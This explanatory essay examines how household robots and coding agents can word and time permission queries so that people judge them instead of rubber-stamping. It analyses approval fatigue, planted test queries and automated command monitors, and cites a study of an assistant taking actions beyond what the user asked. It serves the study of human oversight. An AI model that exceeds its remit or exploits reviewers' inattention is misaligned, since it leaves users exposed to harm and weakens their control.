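# Designing robot queries that elicit engaged judgment rather than reflexive approval

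## What counts as judging a robot's query

A household robot does physical chores, such as clearing a table or folding laundry, and decides for itself how to do them. When it cannot tell whether its next action is safe, it can ask someone who lives in the home. A *query* is a question that a robot asks a person before acting or instead of acting, and the *resident* is the person in the home who answers. A query protects nobody if the resident says yes without considering it, and people who answer many queries have good reason to stop considering them. Designers therefore try to word, time and group queries so that the answer depends on what the robot proposes to do. They need a way to measure whether a design works, and how often people say yes is a nearly useless measure, though it is the obvious one.

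### Why household robots ask

Most robots that attempt varied housework run on a *foundation model*. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) uses the term for a system that developers first train on a very large, general body of data and then adapt to particular tasks. The data may be images and text, video, simulations or recordings of robots at work. These robots attempt tasks in places nobody prepared them for, with mixed success. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, says its machines completed 56% of trials of tidying, towel folding and bed making in 30 unfamiliar homes (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

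A robot can finish a chore exactly as planned and still do harm, because safety in a home often depends on facts that a camera does not show. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. Near electronics, a robot should move a full cup differently from an empty one. A lamp is safe to move unless its cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher, which the robot could then pull off the table. A folded dark cloth may still hold paint from the last job. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues argue that when a robot cannot see the fact that matters, it should check again or ask the user before going on.

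Those are thought experiments, but simulated tests suggest that current models do miss such hazards. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of 91 hazardous household scenes. They were particularly weak on poisoning risks, where actions such as placing medicine within a child's reach led to a hazardous arrangement in 61.1% of episodes.

A robot usually decides when to ask by computing some measure of its confidence and asking when the figure is too low. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) lists thirteen systems that ask people for help. Eight ask to resolve an ambiguity and three ask when certainty is low. The survey also mentions doubt about the safest course of action as a reason to ask, and warns against flooding a human operator with questions.

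Robots asked people for confirmation before foundation models existed. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 68 papers on robots that converse with people. Asking for confirmation, which the robot could do in 24 of the papers, tied for the most common conversational ability. The robot could ask a clarifying question in 17. Confirmation may be explicit ("Do you want…?") or implicit ("I will now…", with a chance to cancel). Robots that fetch and deliver things often ask because correcting a mistake afterwards takes more work than asking a question. Some developers build in a penalty for needless questions, since these slow the conversation and frustrate people.

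In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place* (2026), a design study of robotic furniture for older people, participants frequently requested that the furniture ask for explicit confirmation before closing a drawer or moving. Engineers know how to build this kind of yes-or-no *permission question*, and at least some prospective users request it.

A robot clearing a kitchen finds an unlabeled spray bottle of clear liquid. It plans to store the bottle under the sink with the other cleaning products, beside the bleach, and asks, "May I put this away?" If the bottle holds water for the houseplants, storing it there is harmless. If it holds an acidic descaler or a glass cleaner with ammonia, a leak or a later mix-up could combine it with the bleach and release toxic gas. The robot cannot tell these liquids apart from its camera images, but the resident may well have filled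 the bottle and know what is in it.

The question, though, leaves out the two facts that matter: the robot does not know what is in the bottle, and "away" means next to the bleach. A resident could therefore listen to every word and still approve something dangerous.

### Reflexive approval and its neighbours

*Reflexive approval*, or rubber-stamping, means saying yes whatever the query proposes. *Engaged judgment* means giving an answer that depends on the proposal, so that it would change if the proposal were hazardous. A single yes can't show which of the two occurred, because the difference lies in what the resident would have said about a different proposal. If the robot asks about a box of cereal and then, in the same tone, about the descaler and the bleach, a resident who would approve both just to make the robot go away is approving reflexively, even when the query is about the cereal.

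Engaged judgment can be quick, and it can sometimes be wrong. Refusing a robot's suggestion doesn't prove engagement either, because a resident who dislikes the robot and turns down everything it suggests gives each suggestion no more thought than a resident who always agrees.

Reflexive approval overlaps with *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI system's suggestion when it is wrong. Overreliance describes a mistaken outcome, regardless of how the person reached it. Suppose a resident asks the robot what a bottle contains, gets a confident but false answer ("water"), thinks it over and agrees. The resident has overrelied on the robot despite considering its answer. A resident who reflexively approves a hundred safe proposals has not overrelied, because none of the proposals was wrong, but would have approved them even if they had been dangerous.

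*Habituation* is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. It may be the most common cause of reflexive approval, but approval can be reflexive without it. For example, a guest who is talking on the phone can approve the first question a robot ever asks them without considering it.

Alarm fatigue is a related problem in hospitals, where monitors sound so many needless alarms that staff respond late or silence them. An ignored alarm leaves the problem it signaled as it was, but when someone says yes to a robot's permission question without considering it, the robot goes ahead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses a closer term, "approval fatigue", for when users of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

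Justified trust is the hardest to distinguish from rubber-stamping, because both look like a quick yes from the outside. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes "appropriate reliance" as intervening when a system makes errors while trusting it where it works well. By that definition, a resident with justified trust approves the cereal at once but stops at the unlabelled bottle, because their answer still depends on the proposal.

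One awkward case is a resident who concludes, on good evidence, that the robot is hardly ever wrong, and decides to say yes to everything from then on. That decision may be reasonable, but the queries no longer protect anyone, and the household would lose nothing if the robot stopped asking them. How good the evidence would need to be is a separate question. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 daily mistakes.

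### Two residents with the same approval rate

Suppose that a robot puts 1,000 queries to a resident over some months and that 30 of the proposals are hazardous. (The figure is invented. A low share is plausible, however, if robots err towards caution. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated benchmark of household assistance and safety, wrongful interventions generally outnumbered missed ones, although one of the models often failed to step in when it should have.)

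A careful resident refuses 27 of the 30 hazardous proposals and about 10 of the 970 safe ones, and so approves about 96% of all queries. An inattentive resident who refuses 3% of queries at random, perhaps out of irritation, approves 97% but catches only about one of the 30 hazards.

The approval rates differ by less than one percentage point, and they would be the same if the inattentive resident refused 3.7% of queries at random instead of 3%. A manufacturer that saw only a log of approvals and refusals could not tell which household had a working safeguard.

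The two residents do differ on two other measures. The *catch rate* is the share of hazardous proposals that a person refuses or corrects, and the *false refusal rate* is the share of safe proposals that a person refuses. The careful resident has a catch rate of 90% and a false refusal rate of 1%, while the random resident has a rate of 3% on both. Of all proposals, 3% are hazardous. That share falls to 0.3% among the proposals the careful resident approves, but stays at 3% among those the random resident approves.

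Neither rate is enough without the other, since anyone can reach a perfect catch rate by refusing everything. Psychologists combine them with *signal detection theory*, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe as applicable wherever people must discriminate between two types of stimulus. The idea is that each proposal gives the resident some impression of danger. Hazardous proposals give a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the resident refuses whenever the impression passes a personal threshold. The *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two average impressions, in standard deviations:

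d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.01) is about −2.33. For the careful resident, d′ is 1.28 − (−2.33), or about 3.6. For the random resident, the two terms are equal at any rate of random refusal, so d′ is 0.

It helps to add a wary resident, who can tell what is safe from what is hazardous exactly as well as the careful resident can but refuses on less suspicion.

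| Resident | Catch rate | False refusal rate | Approval rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 96% | 3.6 |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3% | 3% | 97% | 0 |
| Wary | 99% | 10% | 87% | 3.6 |

The wary resident catches nearly all the hazards but also refuses 97 harmless proposals, while the careful resident refuses 10. Their d′ is the same. A frightening message can likewise raise the catch rate merely by lowering people's threshold for refusing, without helping them see which proposals are dangerous. If an experiment comparing query designs reports only the catch rate, readers cannot tell whether a design improved people's judgment or just made them refuse more often.

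*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the signal detection view to people who supervise AI. The formula for d′ assumes that both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal spread, which nobody has checked for household proposals. It also treats all hazards as equal, so missing a scratch on the worktop counts the same as missing a mixture of bleach and ammonia. Gaube's group define the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but d′ doesn't measure severity.

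The formula fails for a resident who approves everything, since z(0) is minus infinity. A common correction adds half a count to each of the four totals (hazards refused, hazards approved, and likewise for safe proposals). For someone who said yes to all 1,000 queries, this gives a d′ of about 1.1. The resident appears modestly skilled only because safe proposals far outnumber hazardous ones. For someone who approves everything, the two raw rates are therefore a better guide than d′.

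### Measuring judgment in practice

The calculation above requires knowing which 30 proposals were hazardous. A real robot doesn't have this information, which is why it asks. Accidents don't reliably provide it either, because a bottle of descaler can stand beside the bleach for years before anything leaks.

An auditor can judge human oversight with a checklist or by testing whether people actually detect bad outputs. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) discuss this choice in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, in connection with the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. An auditor can easily confirm that a stop button exists, or that someone has told the overseer about the tendency to overtrust AI, but a system can satisfy such items while the overseer notices nothing. For example, a robot that asks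 before it stores any chemical would pass a checklist in both of the households above. Tests of detection cost far more, need experienced people to run them, and may not transfer between contexts.

The most direct test of whether a person is judging is the *planted query*, a question whose right answer is already known. Mitchell and her co-authors call such items canaries and cite studies of airport security, where software inserts images of threats into X-rays of baggage to see whether screeners notice them. In a kitchen, the robot might propose to put the oven cleaner in the cupboard with the baby food. It records the answer, does not carry out the action even if the person approves, and explains afterwards that the question was a test. Obviously safe proposals are already common, so the robot does not need to plant any to measure how often the person wrongly refuses.

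The main difficulty is that households will put up with only a few planted queries. If a resident catches 10 out of 20, the estimated catch rate is 50%, but the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take about 96 planted queries. At one a week, 20 queries take nearly five months and 96 take almost two years, by which time the resident's habits may have changed.

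Planted hazards also tend to be more obvious than real ones. Everyone knows to keep oven cleaner away from baby food, and a resident who catches that mistake may still approve the unlabelled bottle. If so, the test overstates how well the household judges the robot's queries. False hazards may also reduce trust. A resident who finds out that the robot proposed something dangerous as a test may question its other proposals, or may mistake the next real hazard for another test. Airport screeners accept fake threats as part of a paid job, but residents haven't agreed to them unless somebody asked beforehand.

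Mitchell and her co-authors also propose monitoring how people respond. If a reviewer takes no longer over a complicated action than over a simple one, or gets faster while approving just as much, attention may be waning. A household robot would compare how long the same resident takes to answer queries about cereal and about cleaning products. The comparison is easy to make and needs no deception, but response times are an unreliable measure in a home. A resident may answer late because they are in the shower, or quickly because they filled the bottle themselves ten minutes ago and know exactly what is in it. In the second case, the quick answer is a well-informed judgment. Someone also has to decide which queries are difficult, and the robot's own estimate is a doubtful basis for that when it is asking because it is uncertain.

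Another sign of reflexive approval is that a resident disagrees with the robot less as they tire. But when disagreement falls over an evening or from month to month, the likely causes include both growing acquiescence and a better robot. A robot that has learned where the household keeps its chemicals will make fewer hazardous proposals and deserve fewer refusals. Proposals may also vary with the time of day, involving medicines at breakfast and mostly plates in the evening. Attributing the change to fatigue therefore requires holding the mix of proposals steady. Planted queries are the obvious way to do that, though they have drawbacks. Refusals are also rare. The careful resident refuses about 37 in 1,000 queries, which leaves very few to compare once they are divided by hour.

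Mitchell and her co-authors add their own measure, which is whether the person seeks more information when the stakes rise. A resident who asks "What's in it?" or walks over to look at the bottle is almost certainly judging the proposal. Silence is harder to interpret, because the resident may already know what's in it.

All of these measures involve monitoring people. Mitchell's paper, which is about workplaces, warns that the data could end up in performance reviews. In a home, a care agency or worried relative might use an older person's missed test queries as evidence that the person should not live alone. The paper also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. For example, a resident who learns that slow answers count as careful can wait before saying yes. For an overseer who misses planted errors, the paper proposes a break, a change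 of duty or retraining, but these remedies depend on having an employer, and a family of two has nobody else to take over.

### Where the evidence comes from

No household trial from 2025 or 2026 is known to have measured a catch rate. Few trials of any kind exist yet, and research in homes has mostly been about other things. In August 2026, startups were only beginning to test humanoid robots for home use, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

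*A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) examined usability, routines and technical faults while participants lived for six weeks with a small robot that guided them through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Designing Robots for Families* (2026), eight families had a robot that gave reminders for about four days and then gave interviews. Neither robot was meant to propose actions that might hurt someone. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) examined what a four-legged robot system could do, and how much mental effort it took to use, when a man with limited mobility used it at home to fetch drinks and microwave food.

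Two other studies are closer to the question. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) had care providers teach a pair of robot arms over three visits to a research house and examined, among other things, how well people's predictions of the robot's performance matched what it did. This bears on whether trust is justified, but not on whether anyone would refuse a dangerous proposal. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), twenty people accepted or rejected a robot's object labels while attending to other tasks. An experimenter could compute a catch rate from a task like that, but the study took place outdoors and wrong labels did not put anyone at risk of poisoning. The *HomeLoop* benchmark covers household hazards, but its residents are simulated.

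Evidence on whether people judge what a machine shows them therefore comes from other settings, mainly computer security warnings, alerts in hospital software, experiments with AI advice, and coding agents that ask before they run a command. Each applies to a kitchen only under certain conditions. Results on security warnings should apply to the extent that the query, like a warning, gets in the way of something else the resident is doing. Clinical alerts go to trained staff who are professionally accountable for what they ignore, so the findings apply best where they depend on the number of alerts and least where they depend on expertise. Experiments with AI advice usually have a known right answer for every item, which makes it possible to measure clearly how often people catch errors, but participants typically work through the items in one sitting with nothing at stake in their own homes.

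Coding agents are the closest match in form, because the software proposes an action and waits for approval. But a developer reads the proposal on a screen and can often undo the result, while a resident may hear it across a noisy room and cannot undo mixing bleach with descaler. The resident can, however, pick up the bottle and look at it. For findings about habituation to apply, the robot's queries must also resemble each other from day to day. They probably will if the same voice asks "May I put this away?" about everything in the kitchen.

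## Why repeated queries stop being read

If a robot asks "May I put this away?" about everything in the kitchen, the person it is asking will eventually stop listening. At least three things can cause this: habituation, experience of false alarms, and a sensible wish to save effort. They often occur together, but a remedy for one may not help with the others.

People habituate to repeated notices without deciding to ignore them. The brain compares each notice with its memory of earlier ones and responds less when they match. Attention should therefore return when the notice looks or sounds different, or when the memory has had time to fade.

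After thirty questions about bottles that all turned out to hold water, a resident may conclude that the robot raises false alarms. Security researchers call this the "crying wolf" effect. A night's sleep doesn't undo that conclusion, and a new chime shouldn't either, once the resident realises that the same robot is asking the same kind of question. Fewer false alarms would help, and so would evidence that some of the alarms were right, but residents rarely get that evidence at home.

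Skipping checks can be reasonable even on the robot's first day. Suppose that 3% of proposals are hazardous and that checking one properly takes 20 seconds, because the resident has to walk over and look. The resident then spends about 11 minutes on checks for every hazard found, which is worthwhile if the hazard is toxic gas but not if it is a scratch on the worktop. If only 0.3% of proposals are hazardous, the time rises to nearly two hours. A designer can improve this trade-off by making checks quicker, marking the serious queries or dropping the trivial ones, but not by changing the voice or colour.

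### Five days in a scanner and three weeks on a phone

The best evidence on habituation comes from two experiments with computer warnings in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). In one, fifteen people lay in a brain scanner at the same time each day for five days while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Each day they saw 260 images for three seconds each, mostly security warnings mixed with screenshots of ordinary software, and rated how serious the warnings were. Twenty warnings always looked the same, while another twenty appeared in four versions, with a symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

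Activity in the parts of the brain that process images fell as warnings were repeated within a session. The average number of fixations (the brief pauses in which the eye takes in detail) also fell, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans showed no significant recovery. When warnings changed their appearance, fixations fell an estimated one-third more slowly within a session and about one-fifth more slowly from day to day, but overnight recovery did not improve.

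The scanner experiment showed people 160 security warnings a day, far more than they would see at home, and only had them rate the warnings, so they had nothing to refuse. The other experiment dealt with both problems. For 15 weekdays, 102 university students used their own Android phones to install and rank three unfamiliar apps a day from what they believed was an independent app store. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that requested any of four permissions: to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. A quiz confirmed that the students knew the list. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, which is a plausible number of queries for a household robot, and about 37% of the warnings included a forbidden permission.

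At the start, students refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the 55 students whose warning always looked the same refused 55%, while the 47 whose warning kept changing refused 76%. The changing warning had 16 variations, half of them animated, and the store rotated through four at a time. Rest helped here too, with the odds that a student would refuse a risky app about twice as high after a break of a day or more, though that estimate is imprecise.

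The students still knew which permissions were dangerous. At the end, they rated their concern about the risky ones at 6.0 out of 7, compared with 2.0 for the safe ones. Their behavior is also hard to explain as a reasonable way to save effort, because more than a third of the warnings were genuine by the rules of the task, and students who recommended too many risky apps risked losing their course credit.

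False-alarm learning is harder to rule out. Installing a risky app never caused any harm, so some students may have learned that the warnings meant nothing. Vance and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it was equally true of both groups, and the group with the changing warning still refused most risky apps. Their reply addresses the 21-point gap between the groups at the end well, but it doesn't explain the 11-point fall in the group with the changing warning. That fall could reflect false-alarm learning, habituation to the variations or boredom with the study. Changing the warning's appearance prevented roughly two-thirds of the 32-point fall seen in the other group.

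This evidence has two limits for a robot designer. The analysis covers only the risky apps, so it gives a catch rate but no false refusal rate. The changing warning also only slowed the decline. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each warning seen cut the odds of a refusal by about 2.7% with the fixed design and 1.2% with the changing one. If those rates held, the odds would take nearly seven weeks to fall as far with the changing warning as they did in three weeks with the fixed one. Nobody has run the experiment for that long, and a household robot would be in service for years.

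### One chime for everything

Habituation to one notice can carry over to another that resembles it, even if the person has never seen the second one. Psychologists call this *generalisation*. A person could therefore habituate to a query about a suspected poison that comes up only twice a year, if it resembles queries they see often.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested it on 600 people online. Participants had ten seconds to sort each picture of Batman as animated or photographic. After each picture, a small box reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to dismiss it. Once during the task, each participant saw one of four browser messages with security implications in place of the score box. Half saw the message after the first picture, before they had seen any score boxes, and the other half saw it after they had dismissed fourteen. The percentages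 below are the shares of people who clicked through, converted from the odds that Vance and colleagues report.

| Message | Resemblance to the score box | Clicked through with no score boxes before | Clicked through after 14 score boxes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share your location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Low | 13% | 8% |
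| Save a program file | Low | 3% | 3% |

Showing people fourteen harmless boxes first nearly doubled the share who gave away their location. The result for the extension is weaker but in the same direction, and the changes in the bottom two rows are no larger than chance would produce. To check that people weren't just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead of a message. People dismissed the duck no faster after fourteen boxes than at the start.

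The task took about five minutes, whereas the same exposure in a home would be spread over days. Vance and colleagues also point out that participants may have learned where and when to click, which would speed up their answers without changing how the brain responds to the message. The response times are also less consistent than the clicks, because people answered the program-file message faster after practice even though it looked nothing like the score box.

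A robot that uses the same chime for finished laundry, a low battery and an unlabelled bottle risks losing the resident's attention. The resident habituates to the chime through messages that need no thought, so it no longer draws attention when the robot first asks about a real hazard. Limiting the robot to two queries a day achieves little if it also chimes for thirty status updates. Other devices add to the exposure. Vance and colleagues cite an analysis of 40,191 Android users who received an average of 26 notifications a day, and residents would apply whatever habits those notifications have formed to a robot that sounds like a phone.

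An easy precaution is to reserve one sound for suspected hazards. The robot could also do something it never does for routine messages, such as stopping and holding up the object. Both suggestions go some way beyond the evidence, which concerns the look of boxes on a screen. Neither team tested sounds, voices or gestures.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Coding agents raise the same problem on a larger scale, because a developer may answer dozens of permission prompts in an afternoon. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 2026 article also describes an experiment that measured the catch rate, which is more useful than the approval rate.

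Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check, in which another AI model screens each command, blocked 937, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, testers caught 6 that the check had missed, and 110 got past both. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

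Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5%, which looks like habituation, could instead reflect differences between the testers. Those who got through 50 prompts before the planted one may have been the fastest clickers, or people whose work produced many trivial prompts, and they might have missed the command at the start too. Randomizing the planted command's position for each tester, and tracking anyone who stopped early, would address this. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position or how many testers were in each group.

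The low catch rate of 13.6% may also not carry over to people with something to lose. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 82% of the 107 software practitioners who answered the questions on agents' permission requests said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment. A resident has to live with the results of a robot's mistakes in the kitchen, and might catch more of them for that reason alone.

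Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an article announcing that the automated check would become the default. The counts may still be right, but the company chose the commands and doesn't report how often the testers refused safe ones. The testers' background also matters, because someone who can't read a command can't recognise a dangerous one. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in the chart caption, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog.

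Even if the result is taken at face value, repetition within the session explains the smaller part of the failure. About 83% of the dangerous commands got through early on, before the testers had seen many prompts. The testers may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work, cared little about a test project, or not understood what they were reading. Having a robot ask fewer questions per day would not directly remove any of those causes.

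People who approve one action after another can do much better than this. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people with no software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7 actions and refused about 6% of the actions that the task required. Treating the two averages as one person's rates gives a d′ of about 1.8, well above the 0 that random refusal would give.

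Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions in a session of about eleven minutes, and more than a third of the proposals were bad. The two studies also counted different things as failures. Almost 90% of those approving every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but unlikely to alarm anyone. Because the studies differ in so many ways, the gap between 13.6% and 59.6% can't show which feature mattered. The gap is still evidence against the idea that a run of approval prompts always ends in rubber-stamping.

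### When skipping the question is sensible

Some of what looks like inattention is people rationing their attention. Claude Code users who reject 3% of single-command prompts reject 39% of the plans that the agent puts forward for approval, according to Anthropic, so they have evidently not stopped reading whatever the agent shows them. A plan comes up less often than a command, and its content varies more. (Plans may also simply be wrong more often, in which case the higher rejection rate says less about attention.)

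Practitioners in the survey by Salerno and colleagues also described rationing their attention. About 77% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. About 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approve by default. These figures are self-reported, so the true rates of carelessness are probably higher.

People don't allocate their attention especially well, however. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. They were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but even there 21% often approved without close review. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of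 action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems that could cause physical or medical harm also reviewed six of the seven types of action less closely than others did.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives manufacturers little reason to hope that a leaflet about household poisoning will make residents read the robot's queries. A survey like this can't show that knowing about incidents makes people careless, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that it does.

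Seeing the system fail may do more to make people careful again than hearing about failures. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short and after the AI had repeatedly done well. Some did this on purpose, while one said that when busy they "might not even realize" it. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which they said "snapped me out of it", but it is unknown whether the effect lasted.

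In a follow-up experiment with 36 people supervising a coding agent, participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure. They often missed defects that didn't, even though they felt confident that they had checked. Most hazards that a household robot asks about also have no visible sign. For example, a cupboard can look tidy with descaler stored beside the bleach. Residents therefore can't rely on visible failures to learn when they have become too relaxed about checking.

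It is hard to tell afterwards whether someone's scrutiny declined through habit or good sense, even with thousands of observations. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient in general.

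Yu and colleagues think that habituation fits best, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has fewer comments to write, and someone with well-founded trust might sensibly inspect less. The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and Yu and colleagues accept that the extra approvals would be rational if it had.

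### How far a new look or sound can help

Varying a query's appearance or sound addresses habituation but not the other two causes. Even for habituation, the app-store result probably overstates how well the method works, because students who looked at the warning again could see the right answer. Each warning listed the permissions a particular app requested, and the students had memorised the four to refuse.

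The question "May I put this away?" leaves out the bleach, so a resident wouldn't learn about it even if the robot used a different voice each day and the resident listened closely every time. Renewed attention might prompt the resident to go and look, which would have some value, but the resident might just as easily listen more closely and say yes without looking.

Real hazards were also far more common in the app store than they are likely to be in a home. When more than a third of warnings are real, people who look again soon find a real one. If only 3% are real, a resident who responds to a new chime will usually find another harmless proposal, and will probably learn that the new chime means no more than the old one. Residents could learn this even faster if the robot varies its signals but uses the most striking sounds for trivial questions.

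Varying a robot's signal can also make it harder to recognise. People learn to use a machine partly because it behaves consistently, and a resident with poor hearing or memory may depend on the usual sound. If the sound differs every time, they could be unsure whether the robot is asking something or the smoke alarm needs a battery. The students in the app-store experiment had an average age of 22, so their results don't show how an older household would cope.

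A reasonable compromise is to keep the same sound for routine notices, give suspected hazards a different one, and vary the hazard sound only slightly so that people still recognise it. This takes little effort and should delay habituation. But designers should improve the question before the chime, because queries about different proposals should be worded differently.

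## Questions that ask for information instead of permission

A resident can answer "May I put this away?" without knowing anything about the bottle in the robot's hand. "What is in this bottle?" is harder to answer without thinking, because "yes" isn't an answer. This is a *content question*, which asks the resident for a fact or a choice. The robot then uses the answer to decide what to do.

### Four ways to ask about the bottle

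The table puts the spray-bottle query in four forms and shows what follows if the resident says "yes" without thinking.

| Form | Query | After an unthinking "yes" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no permission | "May I put this away?" | The robot stores the bottle beside the bleach |
| Choice between options | "Is this water, glass cleaner, descaler or something else?" | The robot has no answer and must ask again |
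| One feature | "Is there anything in this besides water?" | The robot keeps the bottle away from the bleach |
| Open | "What is in this bottle?" | The robot has no answer and must ask again |

When a resident says "yes" to the open question or the choice, the robot can at least detect that something went wrong, but it can't tell from the word alone whether a "yes" to a permission question was careless or considered.

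People cannot answer a good content question correctly by habit, and wording alone does not ensure this. The right answer must also vary enough that no stock reply usually fits. In a house where nearly every spray bottle holds water, residents will come to say "water" as automatically as they say "yes", and will keep saying it after someone fills a bottle with descaler.

The wording of the one-feature question matters a lot when people say yes out of habit. If the robot asks "Is it just water?", a habitual yes leads it to put the descaler with the bleach. Asking whether there is anything besides water is safer, because the robot then keeps the bottle apart after a habitual yes. Some bottles of plain water will stay out on the worktop as a result, but that is only a nuisance.

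Content questions also shift the safety reasoning from the resident to the robot. To answer "May I put this away?" well, the resident has to know what is in the bottle, guess where the robot will put it, and remember that acid and bleach produce toxic gas. Answering "What is in this bottle?" requires only the first of these. This helps a resident who filled the bottle but has never heard of the reaction. It is riskier if the robot knows less chemistry than the resident, and the simulated tests in *Look Before You Jump In* give some reason to worry, since models were particularly weak on poisoning risks. The robot can guard against this by saying what it will do with the answer ("Then I'll keep it away from the bleach"), so the resident can object.

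### How much an answer tells the robot

Information theory offers a way to compare these forms. The *entropy* of an answer measures how unpredictable it is, in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer, and the sum runs over all of them. If residents say yes to 97% of permission questions, the two terms are about 0.04 for yes and 0.15 for no, so an answer carries about 0.19 bits on average. An answer to a question with four equally likely answers carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, about as much as the answers to ten permission questions.

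However, an answer can carry more bits without reflecting more thought. A resident who picks one of four options by rolling a die also produces 2 bits per answer, but none of them concern the bottle. The relevant quantity is *mutual information*, which is how much the answer reduces uncertainty about the thing in question. The careful resident described earlier, who catches 90% of hazards and refuses 1% of safe proposals, gives answers with about 0.23 bits of entropy, of which 0.13 are about whether the proposal is hazardous. The resident who refuses 3% at random gives answers with similar entropy, 0.19 bits, but none of it is about hazards.

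The 2-bit figure also holds only if the four answers are equally likely. If 90% of spray bottles hold water and the rest are split evenly among three other liquids, the answer carries only 0.63 bits, and a resident who always says "water" is right nine times out of ten. A robot therefore learns the most from a content question when it is unsure and every option it offers is plausible.

A yes/no question can provide a full bit of information if both answers are equally likely. A robot that has narrowed a container's contents down to water or descaler, with no idea which, learns as much from "Is it descaler?" as from "Is it water or descaler?" Asking "May I put this away?" provides little information because one answer is nearly always right, and adding more answers that nobody gives would not help.

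### Plans and single permissions

Coding agents seem to offer field evidence that people exercise more judgment when they are shown more information. As mentioned earlier, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single permission requests. At those rates, each answer carries 0.96 bits of information for a plan and 0.19 bits for a permission request. Anthropic interprets the gap in rejection rates as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

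That may be so, but a plan also contains more to object to. Suppose that a user has a 3% chance of objecting to any given step, alone or in a plan, and rejects a plan if they object to any part of it. The chance of rejecting a plan with n steps is then 1 − 0.97ⁿ, which reaches 39% at about 16 steps. Users could therefore produce both figures while giving each step of a long plan no more attention than a single request. Anthropic does not report how long the plans were, and objections to the steps of a real plan are not independent, so the calculation shows only that the gap could arise without a difference in attention.

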